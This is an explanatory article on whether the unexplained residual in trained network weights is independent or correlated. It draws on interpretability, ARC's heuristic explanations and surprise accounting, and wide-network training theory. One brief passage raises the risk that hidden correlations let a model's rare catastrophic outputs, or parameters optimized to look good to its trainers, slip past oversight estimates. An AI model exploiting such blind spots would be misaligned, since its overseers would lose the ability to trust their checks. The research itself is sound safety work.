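# Is the leftover noise in trained neural network weights independent or correlated?

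## What is the leftover noise in trained weights, and why would its independence matter?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or a coded piece of text, and passes it through a series of layers made of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds the products and applies a simple fixed function to the total. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. The results, called activations, go to the next layer. If two consecutive layers each have n neurons, the weights between them form an n-by-n table called the weight matrix W, and n is the width of each layer.

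Before training, a program fills the weight matrices with random numbers, called the initialization. In a standard recipe for ReLU networks, every entry is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2/n. Training then changes these numbers by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, the program picks a small random batch of examples and computes the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. It then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly that way. Training often takes many thousands of steps.

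Trained neural networks usually work, but usually nobody can say how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer these networks, sometimes find part of the answer, but the rest of the weights remain unexplained.

### The residual

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of such a partial answer. The researchers trained 151 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%. The researchers computed from the weights a 64-by-64 matrix that determines how strongly each number in the sequence counts towards the output, and split it into a sum of simple patterns of decreasing strength. The first pattern had a strength of about 7,800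 and the second about 13. The first is easy to interpret: the larger a number, the more it counts. An explanation that stops there leaves all the smaller patterns unexplained.

The leftover noise, or residual, is what remains of the trained weights W after subtracting E, the part an explanation accounts for, so R = W − E. The residual depends on the explanation and shrinks when the explanation accounts for more of the weights. It differs from the initialization because it contains whatever survives of the random starting values plus anything training added that nobody has understood yet.

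The leftover noise doesn't have to be small. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, has spent a long time studying a network with 432 weights that finds the second-largest number in a sequence of ten. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the researchers could describe 5 of the network's 16 hidden neurons fairly well. Most of the other 11 have dense connections that the researchers couldn't make sense of.

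### What "random" can mean

People often call the residual "noise." They may mean that each weight individually has an ordinary value, so a histogram of the weights looks like a bell curve. They may mean that the weights are independent of one another, so knowing some of them doesn't help you guess the rest. Or they may mean that the residual is independent of the data and the other layers it is multiplied with.

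Explaining the network's behavior requires that last kind of independence. Each leftover weight in the residual affects the output only by multiplying an activation, which depends on the input and the earlier layers. Anyone who ignores the residual assumes that these products mostly cancel.

The noise can have the other properties without being independent. For example, a matrix's entries can form a perfect bell curve even if its second row is a copy of its first. Dependence can also exist between layers. Suppose one layer is a matrix A of width n = 10,000, filled with independent draws of variance 2/n, and the next layer is A flipped across its diagonal. Each matrix on its own would pass any test for independent entries. But if we multiply them together (leaving out the ReLU for simplicity), the diagonal entries of the product are about 2, whereas they would be around 0.02 if the second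 matrix were a fresh random draw. The matched pair therefore carries a copy of its input forward.

Suppose a neuron has n = 10,000 inputs and each leftover product is either +1 or −1. If the signs are independent coin flips, the products mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 100 in size, the square root of 10,000. If the products are all +1, the sum is 10,000. The weights can look like coin flips in both cases, because the products are all positive whenever each weight has the same sign as the activation it multiplies. If the explained part of the neuron contributes 2,000, a leftover of 100 has little effect on the output, but a leftover of 10,000 largely determines it.

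Even partial alignment can make the total much larger. If every pair of terms has a correlation of 0.01, far too weak to see in a plot of any one pair, the typical total rises from 100 to about 1,000.

### The presumption of independence

Anyone who has explained part of a network still has to put some number on what the rest contributes. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, describe the usual default. If you know of nothing that links two quantities X and Y, you estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

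E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers. A random number below N is prime with a probability of about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs below N. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many of these pairs, but all the known corrections together raise the estimate by only about 30%. The same reasoning gives the same count for x and x + 1, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighboring numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

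Christiano and his co-authors draw a distinction that matters for neural networks. The probability given by the prime-pair argument accounts only for luck, not for the chance that the person making the argument has overlooked a link. For example, the bad argument about x and x + 1 gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many pairs.

Shared inputs often create correlations that people overlook. In a small logic circuit that Christiano and colleagues analyze, treating every gate as independent gives a 30/64 chance that the output is 1. The true probability is 2/8, because two of the gates share an input. The neurons in an ordinary neural network layer also share inputs, since they all receive the same activations.

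The remedy is to account for the links you know about and presume the remainder is independent, a rule credited to the mathematician Terence Tao. In a network, the explained part contains the known links and the residual is the remainder. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls this kind of account a heuristic explanation: a best guess that assumes no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and that changes when someone points out more. Interpretability researchers already work like this informally. When they find a neuron for curves that feeds a later curve-detecting neuron, they assume that no third neuron cancels the signal until somebody finds one.

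A proof cannot rely on such an assumption. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that give lower bounds on the accuracy of their small transformers, and for the parts they had not explained they had to assume the values that would hurt accuracy most. The brute-force proof, which runs the network on every possible input, takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations and guarantees 99.92% accuracy. A shorter proof that uses some of the network's structure takes 2^25 operations and guarantees 95.3%. At around 2^21 operations, the best guarantee is about 70%. The guarantees weaken, even though the networks are equally accurate in all these cases, because the proofs must allow more for the worst way in which the unexplained parts might combine. The researchers found that this allowance can grow rapidly from one component to the next even where the measured noise is small. In the sum above,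 a proof would have to allow for 10,000 when the true value may well be 100.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concludes that guarantees of this kind will not scale to large networks. Its heuristic explanation of the same transformers, which estimates the error terms instead of bounding them, came much closer to the true accuracy. But unlike a checked proof, a heuristic explanation can be wrong whenever the presumption of independence is wrong, and for rare events it can be wrong by an enormous factor. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of an AI system whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is 10^−18 if the conditions are independent, but 10^−6, a trillion times higher, if they always occur together.

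### Surprise accounting

ARC has also proposed a test for whether an explanation has left structure behind. It measures surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin, and adds two amounts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The explanation gets one bit longer each time it relies on something that could just as easily have been otherwise. The remaining bits measure how unlikely the behavior still looks given the explanation.

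Alignment Research Center's worked example is a logic circuit with two halves that both read the same eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, that is like 256 coin flips that all came up the same way, so the total is 256 bits. Then someone notices that the last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four on random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and reduces the total to about 107.25. Next they notice that the NOT gates in the lower half follow those in the upper half in a regular way. They presume the remaining gates are independent, since the ANDs and ORs look like random choices. The predicted chance of TRUE rises to 78%, but the total only falls to 107.17 bits. Finally they notice that every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other. This makes the lower half the exact negation of the upper half, so the output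 has to be TRUE and the total falls to 23 bits.

The gates in each half were random choices, but the presumption failed because one half was a copy of the other with the signs reversed, much like the flipped matrix above.

On this account, an explanation is complete when its total surprise matches the amount of optimization used to produce the behavior. If the total is higher, some coincidence is still unexplained and may well be in the residual. ARC thinks it has a complete explanation for a network with only 10 weights, which finds the smaller of two numbers and errs about once in 13,000 tries. The explanation in *AlgZoo* has a total surprise of about 40 bits. Of these, 22 bits come from the fact that, in each of two regions of the input space, a pair of slopes determined by the weights agree to within about one part in 2,000. Independent weights would produce both matches about once in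 four million draws. Training made the slopes nearly equal because the task required it, and examining the weights one at a time would not reveal this.

The test is harder to apply to bigger networks because nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimization SGD exerted. The number of bits needed to store the weights is a loose upper limit on this number. ARC has no complete explanation of the 432-weight network by this standard.

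### Two starting positions

Before anyone measures anything, there are decent reasons to expect either answer.

The case for independence starts from the initialization, where every weight is drawn independently. Estimates that rely on this independence do well for untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method, cumulant propagation, that predicts the average output of a wide random network from its weights alone. In some tests it used less than a hundredth of the computation needed to reach the same accuracy by running sample inputs. Training may leave much of this randomness in place. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) starts from the observation that many parameters play no part in a network's computation. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic make a related point in their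 Transformer Circuits Thread. When a layer contains more features than it has room for, the features overlap, and some of the weights between them merely reflect the overlap. The researchers call these weights "essentially noise", which makes the loss worse or at least does not help it. If correlations among those weights would not have improved the loss, there is little reason to expect training to have created them.

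I'd be careful with that word "noise", though.

Weights that are useless to the network can still be correlated with one another or with the data. According to another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, it is unclear even in a one-layer transformer which weights are useful and which are noise that the network tolerates.

SGD gives a reason to doubt that the noise is independent. Each training step moves all the weights together in response to the same errors on the same batch, and the combined change is meant to lower the loss. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not claim that its method for random networks carries over to trained ones. It warns that particular relationships among many activations at once can become much more important in a trained network, and the method would have to track them. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls for a way to break a network into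 simple pieces that cannot "conspire", and points out that gradient descent has heavily optimized the parameters to look good to the people training them. Nobody has spotted any order in the residual, but this is weak evidence against correlation, since people find only the patterns they think to test for.

ARC's answer is that if the presumption of independence fails because the leftover noise is correlated, there should be a reason for the correlation, and someone can add that reason to the explanation. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who now runs ARC, says he thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He puts the odds at less than 50-50 that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon in the first place, as gradient descent does.

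## How can training change the output when each weight barely moves?

Training can leave nearly every weight close to its random starting value and still make the weights, as a group, depend on the data. The simplest network in which this happens has one hidden layer of n neurons, and training changes only the weights after that layer. The Alignment Research Center chose a very wide network of this kind for its first serious attempt to estimate a trained network's behavior.

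Write φ_i(x) for the activation of neuron i on input x. The first-layer weights keep their initial values, so each φ_i is a fixed function. Assume also that the activations have mean square 1, so φ_i(x)² averages 1 over the n neurons. The output is

f(x) = (1/√n) Σ a_i φ_i(x)

The second-layer weights a_i start as independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Independent terms mostly cancel, so dividing by √n keeps the size of the starting output around 1 at any width.

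### One gradient step

Suppose there is a single training example, with input x and target y. Let e = y − f(x) be the error and ½e² the loss. If a_i rises by a small amount, the output rises by φ_i(x)/√n times that amount. A gradient step of size η therefore changes each weight by

Δa_i = η e φ_i(x)/√n

and the output by

Δf(x) = (1/√n) Σ Δa_i φ_i(x) = η e × (1/n) Σ φ_i(x)² = η e

Each weight supplies only about 1/n of the change in the output, but the n contributions add up because they all have the same sign, since φ_i(x)² is never negative. With η = 1, one step removes the whole error. With η = 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error. Every step points in the same direction, so even thousands of small steps take the weights to the same place as one large step.

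Suppose n = 10,000, the starting output is 0 and the target is 3. Each weight moves by 0.03 times its neuron's activation. This change is typically about 0.03, compared with a typical weight size of about 1.

The correlation between a_i and φ_i(x) across the neurons (measured around zero) is the average of a_i φ_i(x). This average equals f(x)/√n, which in this network is the output divided by 100. Training raised the correlation from 0 to 0.03, so the 10,000 products a_i φ_i(x) now add up to 300. With independent weights, the sum would typically be about 100 in absolute value.

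The same thing happens in deeper networks if they are wide enough. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) write in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* that each weight's movement shrinks toward zero as the network gets wider, but together these movements still change the output. They trained ReLU networks of different widths, each with three hidden layers, on 128 images of handwritten digits for about 131,000 steps. The relative change in the output weights shrank like 1/√n, as in the calculation above.

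### Who can see the change

A histogram of the 10,000 weights would not show any of this. The mean square of the weights rises by 0.0009, while the mean square of 10,000 fresh Gaussian draws varies by about 0.014 between sets. The average weight doesn't shift either if the activations are positive about as often as negative. ReLU activations are never negative, so they raise the average by about 0.017, which is still less than two standard errors.

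Someone who knows x can test for the change by running the network on x. With untrained weights, the output would reach 3 or more in about one of every 740 draws of the weights. One such output is decent evidence of training, and more examples make the evidence overwhelming. If 100 training inputs all have targets of 3 or −3, the squares of the trained outputs add up to 900, while untrained weights would give about 100, plus or minus 14.

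The test sometimes requires knowing the targets as well as the inputs. If the targets are 1 and −1, the squares of the trained network's outputs add up to 100, just as they would for noise. But multiplying each output by its target and adding the results gives 100 for the trained network, compared with 0 plus or minus 10 for an untrained one.

The correlation is almost impossible to identify without the data. Any set of 10,000 weights, trained or not, has a correlation of 0.03 or more with about one in 740 randomly chosen lists of activations, so finding such a list proves nothing unless there was a reason to try it beforehand. Someone who sees only the weights in this example can treat them as independent of each other, even though they clearly depend on x.

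### More training examples

With P training inputs, each weight adds up P small pushes:

Δa_i = (1/√n) Σ e_p φ_i(x_p), where the sum runs over the P inputs

Suppose the inputs produce nearly orthogonal activations. That means the overlap between two inputs, the average of φ_i(x_p)φ_i(x_q) over the neurons, is close to zero. The pushes on any one weight then have unrelated signs, and their sum grows like √P. If the errors are about e in size, the typical weight moves by

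e √(P/n)

With errors of 3 and n = 10,000, the movement is 0.3 for 100 examples and about 0.95 for 1,000. Overlaps between random activations are about 1/√n, so the updates for the other examples also disturb each output by about e√(P/n). When P is much smaller than n, one step fits almost everything and a few more steps correct the remaining errors. As P approaches n, the rule understates the movement, because the weights have to fit more examples with little freedom left. For random activations, the movement needed to reach targets of size Y grows more like Y√(P/(n − P)).

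So the change stays hidden in the size of the weights only while P is much smaller than n, and a careful measurement can pick it up earlier than the eye can. For targets of size Y and small P/n, the mean square of the trained weights is about

1 + (P/n)(Y² − 1)

With 100 targets of 3 or −3, the standard deviation of the weights rises from 1 to 1.04, which is too small a change to notice in a plot. But the standard deviation of 10,000 fresh draws varies by only 0.007, so someone who knew the exact starting variance could tell that something had happened. They could not tell what had happened, because independent weights that were all 4% larger would give practically the same histogram. If the targets are 1 and −1, the formula gives no widening.

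### What stays random

The n weights can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. Each of the P training inputs defines one direction in that space, given by its list of activations. Every gradient step is a combination of these P directions, so the weights never move in the n − P directions perpendicular to all of them. Once the error reaches zero, the targets determine the weights' position along the data directions, no matter where the weights started.

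In symbols, let Φ be the n-by-P table whose columns are the activation lists divided by √n, and let Φᵀ be the same table flipped across its diagonal. If the P lists point in genuinely different directions, training to zero error gives

a_final = a_start + Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹(y − Φᵀa_start)

The last bracket in this formula lists the starting errors. The matrix ΦᵀΦ holds the overlaps between inputs, and inverting it corrects for those overlaps. *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* (2025) derives a version of the formula with an extra penalty term.

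Training produces exactly the same distribution of weights as drawing random weights repeatedly and keeping only the draws that fit the data. The coordinates of a standard Gaussian along perpendicular directions are independent, so selecting on the P data directions has no effect on the other n − P. The draws that are kept therefore have the required values along the data directions and fresh noise in all the others, just as trained weights do. Statisticians call this distribution the posterior, meaning the starting distribution updated on the data. In 2017, Matthews and co-authors described the shortcut of taking any random draw and optimizing it until it fits, which they called "sample-then-optimize".

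For this network, then, the presumption of independence needs only a small correction. With n = 10,000 and P = 100, training changes the weights along 100 directions and leaves the random noise unchanged in the other 9,900. Each data direction generally involves all the weights, so individual weights can't be sorted into 100 trained ones and 9,900 random ones.

The same result gives the network's behavior on new inputs. If a new input has zero overlap with all the training inputs, its output has the same distribution as before training, with mean 0 and variance 1. If it instead has an overlap of 0.5 with one training input whose target is 3, and none with the others, its output averages 1.5 over many training runs, with a variance of 0.75. Treating the weights as fresh noise would give an average of 0, so that assumption fails on inputs that resemble the training data, which are often the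 ones people care about.

### The surprise of the fit

If the second layer is treated as fresh noise, the fit must be a coincidence, and the Gaussian formula gives its improbability in bits. The chance of hitting a target exactly is zero, so we count any output within 0.05 of the target as a hit. Random weights give an output that close to 3 with a probability of about 0.00044, which is 11.1 bits of surprise. Hitting a target of 0, the easiest one, would still be 4.6 bits of surprise. The other 6.5 bits come from the target being three standard deviations from 0.

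For P inputs, the starting outputs follow a joint Gaussian whose covariance is the overlap matrix K = ΦᵀΦ. If w is the width of the window around each target (0.1 here), the surprise is approximately

[yᵀK⁻¹y + ln det K]/(2 ln 2) + P log₂(√(2π)/w) bits

When the inputs don't overlap, this is the sum of the separate surprises, so 100 inputs with targets of 3 or −3 come to about 1,110 bits. For given overlaps, the formula doesn't depend on the width n. At n = 10,000, the 11.1 bits for one example are about a thousandth of a bit per weight, and a network 100 times wider would spread them over 100 times as many weights.

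If the outputs start at 0, the term yᵀK⁻¹y is also the total squared distance the weights move. The further training has to move the weights, the more surprising the result. Take two inputs with an overlap of 0.9. If both have a target of 3, the fit takes about 15 bits, compared with 22 bits for two unrelated inputs, because fitting one nearly fits the other. If the targets are 3 and −3, the fit takes about 137 bits, because the network has to give nearly identical inputs opposite outputs, which would almost never happen with random weights.

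Listing the training data explains the coincidence but doesn't necessarily lower the total in surprise accounting, because the list of targets also takes bits to state. For arbitrary targets, the list may add about as many bits as it removes. The total falls substantially only if the targets follow a rule that is shorter to state than the list.

### What the example leaves out

Many training recipes include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. In directions that the data doesn't use, no gradient from the data counteracts this pull, so the starting noise shrinks exponentially. The noise stays independent as it shrinks, and after a long enough run only the part of the weights determined by the data is left.

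A penalty of strength λ that pulls the weights back to their starting values doesn't change them along the unused directions, but *Thompson Sampling in Function Spaces via Neural Operators* shows that the trained weights no longer match the posterior along the data directions. For example, with a single training input and λ = 0.1, the trained weights have a variance of about 0.008 along the data direction, while the correct posterior for a target with measurement noise of variance 0.1 has a variance of 0.091. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) describes a known fix, which is to add random noise of the right size to the targets before training.

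In practice, the Thompson sampling method uses ordinary weight decay, on the grounds that each starting weight in a wide network is very close to zero. This may be harmless when the penalty is weak and training is short. But the argument is risky in general, because those tiny weights together produce the network's entire starting output.

Training on random batches doesn't add new directions for the weights to move in. Each step uses some of the training inputs, so it is still a combination of the same P directions. If the network can fit every example exactly, all the errors vanish by the end of training and the choice of batches stops mattering. That choice does affect the result when training stops early or when an exact fit is impossible, as it usually is once P exceeds n. Lin, Antorán and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling from Gaussian Process Posteriors using Stochastic Gradient Descent*,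 studied unfinished training in closely related models. They found that SGD often predicts accurately even where it converges slowly, and that its predictions stay close to the true posterior both where data is plentiful and far away from any data.

Training the hidden layers is a bigger change. A first-layer weight affects the output only through its neuron's second-layer weight a_i, so its gradient step is proportional to a_i. After a single step, the change in the first layer depends on the second layer's weights, so the two layers are no longer independent, although their initial weights were drawn independently.

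Sample-then-optimize also fails when every layer trains, because two quantities that are equal when only the last layer trains now differ. The first is the covariance between the starting outputs on two inputs, which depends on the overlap of their last-layer activations. The second is how far a training step on one input moves the output on another, which now depends on the weights in every layer. Training therefore no longer removes the starting noise in the right proportions. For infinitely wide networks, He et al. restored the match, but they had to add a fixed random function to each network to supply the missing variance.

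Lee and colleagues show that the outputs of infinitely wide networks still follow a Gaussian when every layer trains by gradient descent on squared error, though this Gaussian isn't, in general, the posterior of any probabilistic model. They checked this on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 neurons each. The mean and variance of the outputs matched the predicted Gaussian throughout training and ended noticeably different from the prediction for training only the last layer. The theory assumes the lazy regime, in which the hidden features hardly change, and they acknowledge that some layers of modern networks may operate far from it.

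## Do networks that learn new features leave more correlation than networks that do not?

Networks that learn new features leave more correlation than networks that do not, at least in the hidden layers, but it is barely detectable in individual weights. Training pushes the weights in directions that match the activations in both kinds of network. In "lazy" networks, which do not learn new features, the effect of this push on the hidden layers fades as the network gets wider, but in feature-learning networks it stays comparable to the effect of the random starting weights. Most of the evidence suggests that language models are in the feature-learning regime.

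### The lazy regime

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Hongler and Gabriel introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018), measures how far a training step on one input moves the output on another. To compute it for two inputs x and x′, differentiate the output with respect to each weight w, once at x and once at x′. Then multiply the two derivatives and add up the products:

Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w)(∂f(x′)/∂w), where the sum runs over all the weights

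A small gradient step of size η changes the output on x by

Δf(x) = η Σ e_p Θ(x, x_p), where e_p is the error on training input x_p

If only the last layer trains, the kernel is the overlap between two lists of activations, and it never changes. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that in general the kernel depends on every weight, is random because the initialization is random, and changes during training.

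Making the network very wide removes the last two problems. The random differences average out over so many weights. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports that Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel approaches a fixed kernel as all the layers widen, provided the training time is bounded. The network then behaves like its linear approximation at initialization.

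Chizat, Oyallon and Bach show in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) that essentially any model, even a narrow one, can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough scale factor. Suppose a model has one weight w, which starts at 1, and its output α(w² − 1) has to reach 3. With α = 1, w has to move from 1 to 2, and the slope of the output doubles along the way. With α = 100, w only has to reach about 1.015, and the slope changes by 1.5%, so the output is almost linear in w over that distance.

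The word "lazy" can be misleading. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that earlier work looked only at single neurons, and that whole hidden layers keep changing however wide they are. If each of n activations changes by about 1/√n, each change vanishes as n grows, but together they can still change the output, as the small weight changes in the last layer do.

A lazy network leaves a residual similar to that of a network that trains only its last layer. Training changes the weights by a combination of fixed lists of derivatives, one for each training input, and the starting noise is unchanged in every other direction. The *Pre-Strings* lecture notes object that lazy training "cannot be the crux of deep learning", because nothing that happens inside such a network during training affects how it learns.

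### What makes the features move

Whether the features move depends a lot on the scale of the output layer. Suppose the output is (1/√n) Σ a_i φ_i, where φ_i is the activation of hidden neuron i, n = 4096, and each a_i is about 1 in size. If the hidden layer has to raise the output by 3, each activation only needs to shift by 3a_i/64, or about 0.05. If the formula divides by n instead of √n, each activation needs to shift by about 3, which changes what the neuron responds to a lot more.

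This smaller output layer is the main difference between NTK scaling and the maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for how starting weights and learning rates should depend on width. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (Everett, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) credits the theory to Greg Yang and Edward Hu. They showed in 2021 that, as width goes to infinity, scaling rules that keep training stable and change the output lead either to feature learning or to a fixed kernel.

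*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) derives µP more simply, using the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input. For a square weight matrix, the condition requires the spectral norms of both the starting matrix and its change to stay around 1 at every width. Under NTK scaling, the norm of the change shrinks like 1/√n as the width n grows.

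The test used networks with three layers of weights and widths n from 16 to 4096, trained to tell airplanes from cars on 200 images. The relative change in the hidden features stayed roughly the same at all widths under µP but fell like 1/√n under NTK scaling. The last layer's alignment with its inputs grew to order 1 under µP, while under NTK scaling it remained at the 1/√n level of an untrained network.

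Finite-width networks do not divide sharply into those that learn new features and those that do not. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which the sizes of the initial weights in different layers produce a continuum between the two regimes.

### A 4096-by-4096 example

If a hidden weight matrix has n = 4096 and independent starting entries of about 1/64 in magnitude, its spectral norm is about 2. If each incoming activation is +1 or −1, each neuron adds up 4,096 terms of about that size, and the sum is typically about 1 in magnitude.

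For a single training example, the gradient is a column of error signals multiplied by a row of activations. Such a matrix has rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same row. Let the change be

ΔW_ij = s_i t_j / 4096

where s and t are lists of +1s and −1s, and t is the list of activations on the training example. Each entry is 64 times smaller than a typical starting weight. But the entries are completely dependent, since only 8,192 signs determine all 16.8 million of them.

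On a random input, the products with t mostly cancel and add up to about 64, so each neuron's total changes by about 64/4096, or 1/64. On the input t itself, all 4,096 products are +1, so each neuron's total changes by 1, which is as much as the starting weights contribute altogether.

| Matrix | Typical entry | Spectral norm | Effect per neuron on a random input | Effect per neuron on the training input |
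|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1/64 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature-learning change (rank one) | 1/4096 | 1 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Independent change with equally small entries | 1/4096 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Lazy change (rank one) | 1/262,144 | 1/64 | 1/4096 | 1/64 |

The lazy change has the same structure as the feature-learning one but is 64 times weaker, and this factor grows with the square root of the width.

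Even the feature-learning change would not show up in a histogram of the weights. It raises the variance of the entries by 0.024%, while the variance in a fresh random matrix of this size typically differs from its expected value by 0.035%. The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, isn't much better as a measure. The change is 1.6% as large as the starting matrix by that norm, but half as large by spectral norm.

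Small changes in individual weights don't show that a network was lazy. Yang and colleagues say the common claim that weights in very wide networks don't move depends on how one measures the movement. In their µP networks, the relative change in Frobenius norm shrank with width, but the change in spectral norm did not.

Real batches contain many examples, so the weight change is a sum of many rank-one pieces, but it still tends to have few important directions. Yang and colleagues computed gradient steps for networks of width 300 on batches of images and measured their stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. The stable rank could have been as high as 300 but stayed below 10 even for large batches, seemingly because the activations and the error signals both vary mainly along a few directions.

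### How closely do trained weights match their inputs?

Everett and colleagues measured how closely weights match activations in language models. They divided the size of a layer's output by the typical sizes of its weights and its inputs, and expressed the result as a power of the number of inputs. The exponent is 0.5 for independent weights and 1 for perfectly matched weights.

One set of measurements comes from models with 1.9 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained with Adam, a relative of SGD that rescales the step for each weight. The exponent started at 0.5 in every layer, as expected for independent weights. In the transformer's ordinary neuron layers, it rose moderately, never above 0.8. In the readout layer, which produces the final output, it peaked above 0.9 under µP and between 0.7 and 0.8 under standard scaling. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, an exponent of 0.7 means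 the output is about 5 times as large as independent weights would give, 0.8 means about 12 times, and 0.9 means about 28 times.

The readout alignment values were highest early in training and then fell. Everett and colleagues suggest that the sum of many updates aligns less well with the data than each update did when it was made. They found similar values in three model sizes and concluded that existing theory may assume too much alignment.

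Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, object that this measure mixes the starting weights with the changes. In the 4096-by-4096 example, the starting weights and the change each contribute about 1 to every neuron on the training input, so the combined output is about 1.4 in size. The exponent is then only 0.54 for the whole matrix, although it is exactly 1 for the change alone. A value near 0.5 is therefore weak evidence of independence. For the whole matrix to reach an exponent of 0.8, the rank-one change would have to be about 12 times as strong.

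Haas and colleagues measured the changes separately in GPT-style models with widths of 256, 1024 and 4096, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters. If alignment broke down in wide models, their measure would be about a quarter as large at width 4096 as at width 256. After about 2,000 batches, the measure varied far less with width than that, although alignment tended to fall as training went on.

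*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025), however, concludes that µP's alignment assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training, even without weight decay. The two results may describe different stages of training. The theory is also most secure at the start. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) defines its alignment exponents only for the first gradient step, where the scaling is easiest to work out.

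These measurements cover whole weight matrices or whole weight changes, including whatever part an explanation would account for, so none of them measures the residual alone.

### Starting weights can become correlated without moving

Activations can also align with weights that training has not changed, because the error signals that update an early layer first pass back through the later layers' initial weights.

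Suppose a readout neuron has 4,096 starting weights, each +1/64 or −1/64 at random, and training shifts each incoming activation by 1 in the direction that matches the sign of its weight. The neuron's output changes by 64. If the directions of the shifts were unrelated to the weights, the output would change by about 1.

Everett and colleagues assumed in their scaling rules that this kind of alignment stays small. Haas and colleagues measured it separately for the readout layer, and their results don't support the assumption. This weakens the case for treating starting weights as noise just because they were drawn at random.

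In the hidden layers, the theory predicts no such growth in size. The matrix in the example has a spectral norm of 2, so no alignment can make its output more than about twice as large as usual, but the output's direction can still be far from random. If we ignore the ReLU, an error signal g passes back through the starting matrix W₀ to become W₀ᵀg, and the earlier activations change along that direction. Passing this change forward through W₀ gives a result proportional to W₀W₀ᵀg, whose correlation with g is about 0.71 in absolute value. If a fresh random matrix replaced W₀ in the forward pass only, the correlation would typically be about 0.016. The same effect occurs when the matrix and its flipped copy carry their input forward.

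The effect occurs whether or not a network learns new features. But at this width, the activations change about 64 times as much in a network that does, so that much more correlated input passes through the starting weights.

### Correlations that grow while the loss looks flat

Sparse parity is a simple task that requires a network to form features almost from scratch. The input is a list of d bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k secret bits. With d = 51 and k = 4, there are 249,900 possible sets of secret bits. About 20 random examples are usually enough to identify the right set in principle, but finding it is hard because no single bit, pair or triple of bits is correlated with the answer.

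Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that a variety of networks learn this task with SGD. The error does not improve for a long time and then drops abruptly. On small instances, the number of steps is about d to a power that grows with k. They show that SGD makes steady progress before the drop by amplifying a slight difference in the gradient, rather than searching at random until it finds the secret bits.

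A single neuron shows how small this difference can be. Suppose a ReLU neuron starts with equal positive weights on all 51 bits, so it is active whenever most of them are +1. Averaged over all inputs, and up to a common factor, the gradient is about 0.0011 in size for the weight on each of the four secret bits and 0.00007 for the weight on each of the others. The secret bits get a larger gradient because the neuron's activity is a majority vote, which correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits. The answer times a secret bit is a product of three bits, and the answer times any other bit is a product of five.

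In a batch of 32 examples, the random error in each of these gradients is about 0.125, roughly 100 times the signal. The accumulated signal would match the accumulated noise only after about 12,000 batches. During that time, the four secret weights drift together while the loss looks flat.

Someone trying to explain the network from its behavior at this stage would find nothing to explain, so they would leave all the weights in the residual. A perfectly lazy network would have no such drift to amplify, because its features don't change.

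Later work has narrowed down how hard the task is. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a result for a version of SGD that uses only the sign of each gradient. This version needs only about log d steps, up to a constant factor, if each batch has around d^(k−1) examples. For 51 bits with 4 secret ones, that is about 133,000 examples per batch, the same order of magnitude as the roughly 380,000 in the single-neuron calculation.

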